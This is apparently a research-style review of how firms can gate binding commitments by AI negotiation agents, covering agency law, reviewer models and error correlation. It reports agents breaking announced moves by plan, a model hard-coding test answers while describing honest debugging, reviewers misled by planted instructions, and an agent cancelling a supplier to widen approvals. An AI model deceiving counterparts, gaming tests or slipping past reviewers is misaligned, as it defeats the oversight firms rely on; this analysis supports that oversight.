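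Fokou tested the checks by feeding them 280 harmful actions directly, as though an attacker had taken full control of the agent, because the three models first tried as agents refused to propose such actions. In the default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 and refused none of 50 legitimate actions. The separate language model misjudged the three that got through. A stricter configuration, which applied the classifier to every type of action, blocked all 280 but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in early tests, which apparently used the same set of attacks, so unfamiliar attacks would probably succeed more often.

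Sovereign Agentic Loops is a design for agents that manage cloud servers. An action goes ahead only if it passes two checks. The first compares the action with written policy and the true state of the system, and the second compares the agent's stated reason with live data. For example, if an agent proposes to shut down a server because its processor is overloaded, but monitoring shows a load of 15%, the second check blocks the shutdown even if policy would allow it. In a simulation with 2,500 unsafe proposals, the first check stopped 2,325 and the second stopped the other 175. All 7,500 routine proposals went through, and the median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

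The check on reasons makes an agent's written reasoning matter more than the other checks do, because a false reason blocks the action. Firm A could use it to compare the claim that B is still flexible with the negotiation record. But a true reason can accompany a bad proposal. B may well be flexible now but likely to commit within the hour. Someone has to weigh that risk, which neither a policy file nor a comparison with monitoring data will do.

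He and Yu also prove that no action can violate policy, provided every change to the system passes through their gate. They ensure this by keeping all the credentials inside the gate, but an agent doesn't need a credential to make a commitment in words. Fokou's system saves copies of files so that it can restore them, but it can't take back an email. Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

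### Announcing a commitment and making one

Firm A's agent can write "70 or no deal" without any key. That sentence doesn't yet bind the firm, and the agent may not intend to keep to it.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others and then chose its actual move. Announcing a move did not reduce an agent's payoff, and the rules did not require the agent to make the move it had announced.

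The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on both the game and the model. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game. In another game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none. A model's good record in one kind of negotiation is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its word in another.

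In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agent had usually written in its private plan that it would announce one move and make another. This was true of more than 90% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in the Diner's Dilemma. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one player must accept a loss to save the group, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what happens inside the model. Broken announcements also don't always hurt anyone. Groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one and did better than if they had all kept their word.

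Models also differed in how they treated other players' announcements. Llama tended to treat announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned an average of 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. It was much smaller in the other games, where following an announcement doesn't directly give money to players who ignore it.

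If B's agent behaves like Llama, an empty threat from A's agent could make it give up 20 of its 50. If it behaves like Claude, it may ignore the threat even when A has in fact committed. A gate therefore can't treat all bargaining messages alike. Requiring approval for every message would make negotiation very slow, but a threat or promise that would be damaging to withdraw, such as one made to the press, should require approval even though it needs no signature.

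### When words bind the firm

An agent's words can also create a legal obligation. Under the standard US definition, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what its principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to take the action. This authority can extend beyond explicit instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has the authority to pay $150 for a courier, even though another service costs $75. By the same logic, if Firm A tells its agent to "get us a deal with B by Friday", it may give the agent more authority than it intended. The firm can limit the agent's actual authority by instructing it to negotiate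 but not accept terms.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, adds that it can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". So Firm A's agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming that it can sign, but the firm might create it by introducing the agent as its head of procurement, or by honouring several deals that the agent had agreed by email. The gate doesn't protect A here, because it sits inside A's computers and B's belief is no less reasonable if B has never heard of it.

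Staying silent can also bind a firm. Under estoppel, according to Open Casebook, a principal is liable if it knew that a third party wrongly believed in the agent's authority and took no reasonable steps to correct the mistake. Suppose A's agent tells B that they have a deal, but the deliberator then refuses it. If A does nothing, B could cite the record of the refusal as evidence of what A knew.

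How well these rules fit software is unsettled. Desai and Riedl point out that agency law presumes an agent that consents to its role and wants to avoid liability. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for it personally, which a program can't do. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* contrasts applying agency law to autonomous software with treating the software as a tool of its user. Either approach can leave the firm responsible. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) interprets a California statute to mean that an AI system's autonomy does not break the chain of accountability.

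A Canadian case shows that an agent can make its owner liable just by giving a customer wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

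Air Canada's chatbot had no power to issue refunds, so a gate on payments would not have prevented the loss. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, that is, for failing to take reasonable care that the chatbot's statements were accurate. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and it did not rely on apparent authority.

A customer's own conduct can weaken a claim based on a chatbot's promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, by Hinojosa, discusses a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa considers this an easier case because of the customer's behavior, but argues that businesses should generally stand behind their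 chatbots' promises and that a standard disclaimer should not be enough to avoid liability.

### What to tell the other side

Before the talks begin, Firm A should tell B that its agent can negotiate but can't accept terms, and that nothing the agent writes binds the firm. It should also explain how B can recognise a binding commitment, for instance by a digital signature that only the gate can produce. This notice should probably appear in the negotiation itself, since in *Moffatt* a correct statement on a linked page did not help Air Canada. If the agent exceeds its authority anyway, A should correct the mistake promptly.

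B's software can enforce the same rule. Desai and Riedl observe that an agent can't complete an online purchase unless the seller's system cooperates. If B's system rejects any acceptance without the gate's signature, a stray "agreed" from A's agent has no effect, even if B's agent takes it as an acceptance. The signature also helps A when it wants to commit, because B can tell an approved "70 or no deal" from a bluff. The notice will also affect the bargaining, since B knows that any deal needs a second decision.

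Such a notice does not excuse false statements of fact. If A's agent wrongly assures B that the factory has spare capacity and B turns down other work as a result, A could be liable even though the agent never signed or promised anything. Preventing that requires checks on what the agent says as well as a gate on what it can commit to.

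## What the deliberator sees and what its decision controls

With a complete gate, Firm A's agent can't sign on its own. But the deliberator's reasoning matters only if it affects the verdict and the verdict affects the deal Firm A ends up with. Both effects depend on what the deliberator reads and what it is allowed to choose.

### Two routes to an answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish two routes by which a prompt can influence a model's answer. The prompt *P* can shape the chain of thought *C*, which then shapes the answer *A* (*P* → *C* → *A*), or it can shape the answer directly, without the written reasoning playing a part (*P* → *A*). Suppose a proposal mentions that the finance director is in favour, and the deliberator writes a page about B's likely behaviour and approves. If it approved because of the finance director's support,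 the prompt influenced the answer by the direct route.

Reasoning that really carries the decision should pass three tests.

- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning determines the answer, so someone who reads only the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the verdict. In symbols, the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. A page that lists points on both sides and then stops would fail.
- **Completeness.** Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. The finance director example fails, because the page leaves out something that helps to predict the approval.
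- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer. Nobody can establish this by reading a transcript. Someone has to alter the reasoning and see what happens.

Reasoning can pass one test and fail another. A tidy justification written after the decision is sufficient but not necessary.

To measure sufficiency, Jia, Benton and Easley give the reasoning to a second model and calculate its uncertainty (entropy) about the answer. They measure the other two properties by how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. They tested these measures on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order. A measure based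 on blocking the model's access to its reasoning when it answered ranked them in the reverse order.

That last result is a reason for caution about the most obvious test, deleting the reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of test to detect reasoning written after the fact. It also tests replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler and paraphrasing it. If filler works as well as the original reasoning, the content was not needed. If a faithful paraphrase changes the answer, the wording may have carried something that a human reader would miss.

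### Training a model to use the visible route

Ordinary training can teach a model to use the direct route. Jia, Benton and Easley trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. The model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned it.

They then tried four ways of weakening the direct route during training. All four made the model mention the guess much more often. The most consistent method, which lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights, also made the model noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

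In a second experiment, a larger Gemma model had to repair faulty programs and could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers to the visible tests. Every version learned to cheat, and success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the model described honest debugging in its reasoning and almost never revealed that it was hard-coding answers. Models trained with three of the four alternative methods revealed this in their reasoning far more often.

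The benefit also extended to a kind of hint that was absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong ones. It followed the wrong hints about as often after either kind of training. With the alternative method, its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while ordinary training made such mentions rarer over time.

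This kind of training could therefore make a deliberator's bad reasons easier to spot, but it wouldn't reliably stop the deliberator from acting on them. A firm that rents a commercial model also couldn't use it, because the firm doesn't control how the model is trained. The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters.

### Four ways to divide the decision

Adding a second model creates more ways to influence the outcome. The acting agent can affect it through the terms it proposes and the arguments it makes for them. The deliberator can also give a verdict that doesn't depend on its own reasoning. Four designs handle these problems differently.

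In the basic arrangement, the deliberator can veto the agent's proposal, so the agent can't commit alone. But the agent still picks the terms and writes the case for them.

**The deliberator could set terms before the talks begin.** For example, it could let the agent commit to any demand up to 50, and to demands between 50 and 70 only with evidence that B is very unlikely to bind itself. The gate would then check each proposal against these terms. The deliberator can't rationalise a draft deal because none exists when it sets the terms. The court in *Metcalf* wanted environmental assessments done early for much the same reason.

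People seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Plans also give users more to disagree with, which may explain part of the gap. But terms set early can go out of date, and the agent will choose by its own criteria among the options they allow.

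**The deliberator can decide without seeing the proposal** or the agent's case for it, so that case can't sway the decision. The deliberator receives Firm A's goals and the negotiation record, and answers a neutral question about what, if anything, the firm should commit to now. A program compares the answer with the agent's proposal and allows the commitment only if the two match closely enough.

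It is hard to compare the deliberator's recommendation with the agent's proposal. If the deliberator recommends 50 and the agent proposes 52, both may be sensible. A narrow tolerance would block many good deals, while a wide one would let the agent decide. Contracts with thirty clauses are even harder to compare, and a model brought in to do it would have to read the proposal. The agent also wrote half of the negotiation record, so it could plant its arguments there. Nobody appears to have published a test of this design for binding commitments.

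Kokotajlo's Mind/Face proposal, formerly called Shoggoth/Face, splits an assistant into a model that reasons (the Mind) and a model that turns the reasoning into output (the Face). Developers train the Face to produce answers that people like, but avoid training the Mind's reasoning to look good. This is meant to give the Mind little incentive to hide anything in its reasoning.

Abram Demski, who discussed the idea with Kokotajlo, expects the Mind to plan some deceptions openly and the Face to conceal them, which would let developers detect the mismatch. He likes the split as an experiment but doubts it makes sense as a safety method for deployed systems. Developers who promise not to train against the reasoning can look at it, but they have a financial incentive to do little about what they find. The reasoning might also contain patterns that influence the Face but mean nothing to a human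 reader. Paraphrasing would remove them only if the paraphraser were good enough.

Mind/Face gives neither model a veto, so a firm that wanted one would have to adapt it. One model could write an assessment of the proposal, a program could delete the assessment's conclusion, and a second model could give the verdict after seeing only what remained. The facts of the case could then affect the verdict only through the assessment. But if the first model had decided to approve at the start, it could write a one-sided assessment, and the second would probably follow it.

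| Design | Agent's influence through its choice of terms | Agent's influence through its arguments | Can the verdict bypass the written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Large | Yes, unless the firm withholds them | Yes |
| Terms first | Limited by the terms | None, if the deliberator sets the terms alone | Yes |
| Decision without the proposal | Limited by the tolerance | Only through the negotiation record | Yes |
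| Adapted Mind/Face | Large | Yes, through the first model's assessment | No, but the first model can decide before writing |

### Why a good veto can still produce a bad deal

The agent's power to choose the terms is easy to underestimate. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses the same problem in politics, where one party chooses the proposal and the others can only accept it or keep the status quo.

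Suppose Firm A's agent can propose a binding order for parts. With no deal the order is 0. The deliberator correctly judges that 40,000 parts would be best for the firm, and that an order gets worse the further it is from 40,000 in either direction. The agent wants 100,000, perhaps because its instructions emphasise volume discounts. In thousands, the value of an order *x* to the firm is

*u*(*x*) = −|*x* − 40|.

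Refusing leaves the firm at 0, which is worth −40. The deliberator therefore approves any order from 0 to 80, since each is worth at least −40. The agent proposes 80 and gets it. (If the deliberator refused ties, the agent would propose slightly less.) Firm A is no better off than with no deal, even though the deliberator investigated honestly and made no mistake.

More generally, let *q* be the status quo, *m* the deliberator's ideal and *a* the agent's ideal, with *q* ≤ *m* ≤ *a*. The agent obtains the smaller of *a* and 2*m* − *q*. If the firm already had an order for 30, the agent could get only 50. If no deal were as bad for the firm as an order of −20 on this scale, the agent could get the full 100. An agent that quietly cancels A's other supplier therefore puts pressure on the firm and also widens the range of proposals that a careful deliberator will approve.

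Changing what the deliberator can choose solves this problem, but more thorough reasoning about the single proposal doesn't. If the deliberator had set a limit of 50 in advance, the agent would have proposed 50. Refusal also becomes more effective if the agent can submit another proposal, because the deliberator then compares 80 with the better offer it might get next, as long as the deal doesn't expire first.

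### Requiring an alternative

Another remedy is to make the deliberator choose between the proposal and at least one serious alternative. If its options were 80, 40 and no deal, it would pick 40.

Whether the agent can steer the decision depends partly on who supplies the alternative. An agent that had to submit two proposals could offer orders of 80 and 95, and the deliberator would still approve 80. A fixed rule can fail too. If the firm always added an option for half the quantity requested, the agent could ask for 160 so that the halved order was 80. A separate model that wrote the alternative from the negotiation record would be harder to manipulate this way, provided it did not see the agent's figure first.

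In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that compares an agent's proposed action with an alternative, either a refusal or a second course of action, before anything runs. A trained network estimates the value of each, and the controller chooses the option with the higher value after adjusting for how cautious it should be.

PROVISO also tracks where information came from. Trusted information comes from the user and the people who set up the system. External information includes web pages, documents and tool output. For example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but only trusted information can authorise the recipient. The system therefore has grounds to reject a transfer to C, and it can choose to pay B rather than leave the bill unpaid.

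Only one of the four main tests gave the controller a second course of action to consider. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks planted in what an agent reads, the controller chose between the agent's original attempt and a recovery attempt. Attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of cases, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks while under attack. With the next-best defence, attackers succeeded in 3.5% of cases and the agent completed 83.4% of its tasks. In the other three tests, the only alternative was to refuse. On individual tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones.

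These results are good, but they don't show how much the second candidate contributed, because the main component tests removed other parts of the system. One of those tests is still relevant to deliberation. In a simulated payment task, the controller normally consults its stored information twice, using what it found the first time to guide the second consultation. Without the second consultation, its score fell from 88.5% to 78.5%, and the loss was 13 percentage points larger when trusted and external information conflicted.

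Firm A couldn't copy the design directly. PROVISO tried both AgentDojo candidates in a restored copy of the environment before choosing, and nobody can restore B's agent to the moment before a threat. Yan and colleagues also trained the controller separately for each benchmark on cases with known outcomes, and a firm may have few such cases for large contracts. They did not test attacks designed against PROVISO.

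### Should the deliberator read the agent's arguments?

After hours of negotiation, the agent may have information that the deliberator would otherwise miss, but it may also be good at making a poor deal sound sensible.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured both effects in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had language models judge whether another model's answers were correct, first from the answers alone and then with the reasoning behind them. The table shows the results for 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got 23.2% of them right. Each figure is a share of all 500 answers.

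| Judge | False approvals, answer only | False approvals, with reasoning | False refusals, answer only | False refusals, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 65.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.6% | 57.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Seeing the reasoning behind an answer made the weaker judges more likely to accept wrong answers, but it helped two of the three stronger judges find mistakes. On questions that required several facts, though, it made two of the stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, slightly less accurate overall because they rejected more correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

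Style also affected the judges. When Tu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. A deliberator might therefore approve a deal partly because the case for it reads smoothly. Today's models are stronger than these judges, but they would also be reading arguments from stronger agents. Unlike the reasoning in this experiment, an agent's proposal would be written to win approval.

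### What two deployed reviewers may read

Two companies have described reviewers that approve or block the actions of their coding agents, and they made different choices about what to withhold.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the exact commands the agent wants to run. The system removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since an attacker could have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the commands, the reviewer caught even more of these actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

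The review has two stages. First, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, and is told to err towards blocking. It considers the same material again, with written reasoning, only if the first verdict is "block". The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With the second stage, false refusals fell to 0.4% but false approvals rose to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, false approvals rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

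In this design, most approvals involve no written reasoning, and when reasoning does occur, it can change the verdict only from refusal to approval. That makes sense for a coding agent that runs thousands of mostly harmless commands, but a binding commitment needs the reverse. For commitments, a firm could keep the quick check as a way to refuse and require reasoning for every approval.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Firm A's deliberator could make the same mistake with an instruction to "get us a deal by Friday".

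Later changes gave the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. Mainly because of this, the share of attacks it missed in a set devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers shown the same commands caught 13.6%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on 128 scenarios with a less favourable result. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of those 115 may have been file edits that the system allows without review, but the miss rate was still 70% among the types of action that the reviewer does check. Such a reviewer's error rate evidently depends heavily on how ambiguous the instructions are.

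According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for its Codex agent typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of its commands, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved 99.1% of the real requests that reached it. In artificial tests, it refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of attacks from planted instructions. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

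These figures don't show which company chose better, because the test cases differed. In a direct comparison commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 planted attacks on each of three Claude models with auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without any reviewer, the average success rate was only 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore comes from the agents themselves, so this comparison doesn't show which company chose better either.

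Firm A can't withhold as much as Anthropic does, because its deliberator needs the negotiation record. The deliberator should get that record directly from the messaging system, with B's messages marked as external information that can supply facts but can't authorise anything.

The deliberator could write a provisional verdict from the record and the exact terms of the commitment before reading the agent's arguments. To change a refusal to an approval, it would then have to cite a fact that it could check and had previously missed. This should keep most of the useful information while making persuasion easier to detect, although the deliberator might become attached to its first verdict.

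### Whether the problem only moves

Since the deliberator can pre-decide too, a sceptic could fairly conclude that separation only moves the empty step to another model.

If the gate covers every way of committing, three things hold by construction: the agent can't bind the firm without an approval, arguments that never reach the deliberator can't persuade it, and terms set before the agent makes a proposal can't be tailored to that proposal. These guarantees don't make the verdict depend on the deliberator's reasoning. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors in the written reasoning of eleven leading models. In about a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Ignoring a planted error can be correct, but it means the written steps didn't produce the answer.

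Moving deliberation to a separate model still helps in two ways. The acting agent is in a race and gains by settling early, but the deliberator has no deal of its own to close, so it lacks this incentive unless the firm rewards it for approvals. The firm can also rerun the deliberator on altered facts without disturbing the live negotiation, which makes an empty deliberation easier to detect.

A firm can go further and take the verdict away from the deliberator. The deliberator would write only its estimate of the chance that B is binding itself, with the evidence for it, and a program would refuse "70 or no deal" if the estimate was 0.4 or higher and approve it otherwise. A deliberator that had already settled on approval could still write 0.35 and then find reasons for it, so the estimate might not come from the evidence. But an estimate is easier to check than a verdict. The firm can check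 it against the record, and after enough negotiations it can compare the estimates with how often its counterparts bound themselves.

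## Choosing a deliberator that does not share the agent's errors

A deliberator can read the whole record, reason from it and still approve a bad deal if it makes the same mistake as the agent. Firm A has six candidates for the role, and each has something different in common with the agent. (A model family is a group of related models, usually from one developer.)

| Candidate | What it shares with the agent |
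|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Its training, everything it has read, and apparent authorship of the proposal |
| The same model in a fresh context | Its training |
| Another model from the same developer | Probably much of the training data and many of the methods |
| A model from a different family | Probably much of the public text it learned from |
| A rule-based check | Nothing, unless the agent's model wrote the rules |
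| A person | No training, but possibly the agent's account of the talks |

### What a shared error costs

As in the earlier example, let the agent propose a bad commitment in 10% of cases (*p* = 0.1) and the deliberator misjudge 20% (*q* = 0.2), so that independent errors give 2% false approvals. If the errors are not independent, the rate also depends on the error correlation, *ρ*. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then *ρ* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. Their covariance is *P*(both wrong) − *pq*, and it also equals *ρ* times the two standard deviations, so

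*P*(both wrong) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that accept the same false claim. In Firm A's case the two square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second term is 0.12*ρ*. A correlation of 0.25 makes that term 0.03, which raises false approvals from 2% to 5%.

| Error correlation | False approvals (of all cases) | Share of bad proposals approved | False refusals (of all cases) |
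|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% | 16.8% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 68% | 13.2% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 reduces the share of bad proposals the deliberator catches from four-fifths to half. The correlation can't go above about 0.67 here, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the agent is. False refusals fall as the correlation rises, because the deliberator makes the same number of mistakes overall but more of them fall on bad proposals. A firm that tracked only its false refusals would therefore think that the most correlated deliberator was the best.

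### Two-stage screening

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) model organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and study how an organisation's structure combines those errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, whereas in a polyarchy one approval is enough. An agent and its deliberator form a two-level hierarchy, because the agent selects deals and the deliberator then screens them again.

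If each stage passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, requiring approval from two independent stages passes 81% of the good and 4% of the bad. If either stage could approve alone, 99% and 36% would pass. Adding the second required stage blocks another 9 of every 100 good proposals Firm A considers and another 16 of every 100 bad ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, the second stage is worthwhile only when a bad commitment loses more than about five times what a good one earns, since (0.9 × 0.09) / (0.1 × 0.16) ≈ 5.1. A loss that large is plausible for a contract that ties the firm up for years, but less so for a routine order.

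If the two stages' decisions have a correlation of 0.25 among good proposals and among bad ones, they pass 83% of the good proposals and 8% of the bad. That is twice as many bad proposals as independent stages would pass, and only two more of every hundred good ones. Three independent stages would pass only 0.8% of bad proposals, but also only 73% of good ones. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cost of each evaluation to this trade-off and works out how many evaluators an organisation should have.

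### The same model in the same conversation

The simplest way to add deliberation is to ask the agent, in a follow-up question, whether its proposal is safe to sign. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge their own work in this way. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. They compared how a model rated the same action in the reply that produced it, in answer to a later question in the same conversation, and in a new conversation where the user presented the action. They tested ten models on coding, computer use and some simpler tasks.

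Researchers had GPT-5 rate its own code patches and ran tests to see which ones worked. When it rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch came from an earlier turn and 0.89 when it came from the same reply. In those two cases, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the failing patches harder to catch.

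Another test used insecure patches that the models had written after following instructions planted in the code. In one setting, self-attribution bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In new conversations, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between prompts that named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

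A developer could easily miss this problem in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own earlier work. The bias is strongest when a model actually wrote what it is judging. Developers often test reviewers on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. A reviewer could have an AUROC of 0.99 on such a test but only about 0.9 on its own work, which could lead the developer to set the approval threshold too low. Firm A should test its deliberator on proposals its agent has just written, in the live system's format.

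### The same model in a fresh context

Starting a new conversation is easy and removes most of this bias, but it seems to improve ordinary review only modestly. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session and 27.1% for a single review in the original session. The 1.5-point advantage over the single review could be chance.

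A model given a fresh context also has the same gaps in its knowledge. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review finished code without knowing which model wrote it. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected their own correct implementations less often than others', so part of the gap is leniency towards familiar work rather than failure to spot particular mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of the others'.

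No model reviewed well. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, and even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations. One likely reason is that the code's easy mistakes were gone, because its authors had already submitted it as finished. A deliberator has the same difficulty, because it sees only proposals that the agent already considers good.

### Why the published correlations are not interchangeable

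If the agent's own model is a poor choice, it matters how different the other models are. Researchers have measured this in at least five ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each option and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the Pearson correlation of right-or-wrong scores, which is the *ρ* in the formula. Gorbett and colleagues also use this correlation, but only on false claims.

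Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports a tetrachoric correlation. This estimates the correlation between the models' hidden scores, assuming that each model has a continuous hidden score on every question and fails when that score drops below some threshold. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three developers for the probability of real events and correlated their signed errors, meaning the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0).

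| Study | Reported figure | Does it fit the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 60% on one set of questions, where guessing would give 33% | No, it covers only cases where both are wrong |
| Goel and colleagues | No single figure, but mistakes grow more similar as models improve | No |
| Kohli | 0.39 on average | Yes |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the pairing and method | Yes, for false claims |
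| Chen | 0.78 tetrachoric, 0.53 Pearson, on the same answers | Only the Pearson figure |
| Spiro | 0.77 on average | No |

Putting Spiro's 0.77 into the formula would give 11.2% false approvals, which is impossible because only 10% of the deals the agent proposes are bad. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any two deliberators, because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer. Even a Pearson correlation from another task is only a rough guide, since its maximum depends on how often each model errs.

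Some of Spiro's 0.77 error correlation also reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Spiro compares the figure with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The comparison still matters to Firm A because its deliberator has to forecast whether B will bind itself.

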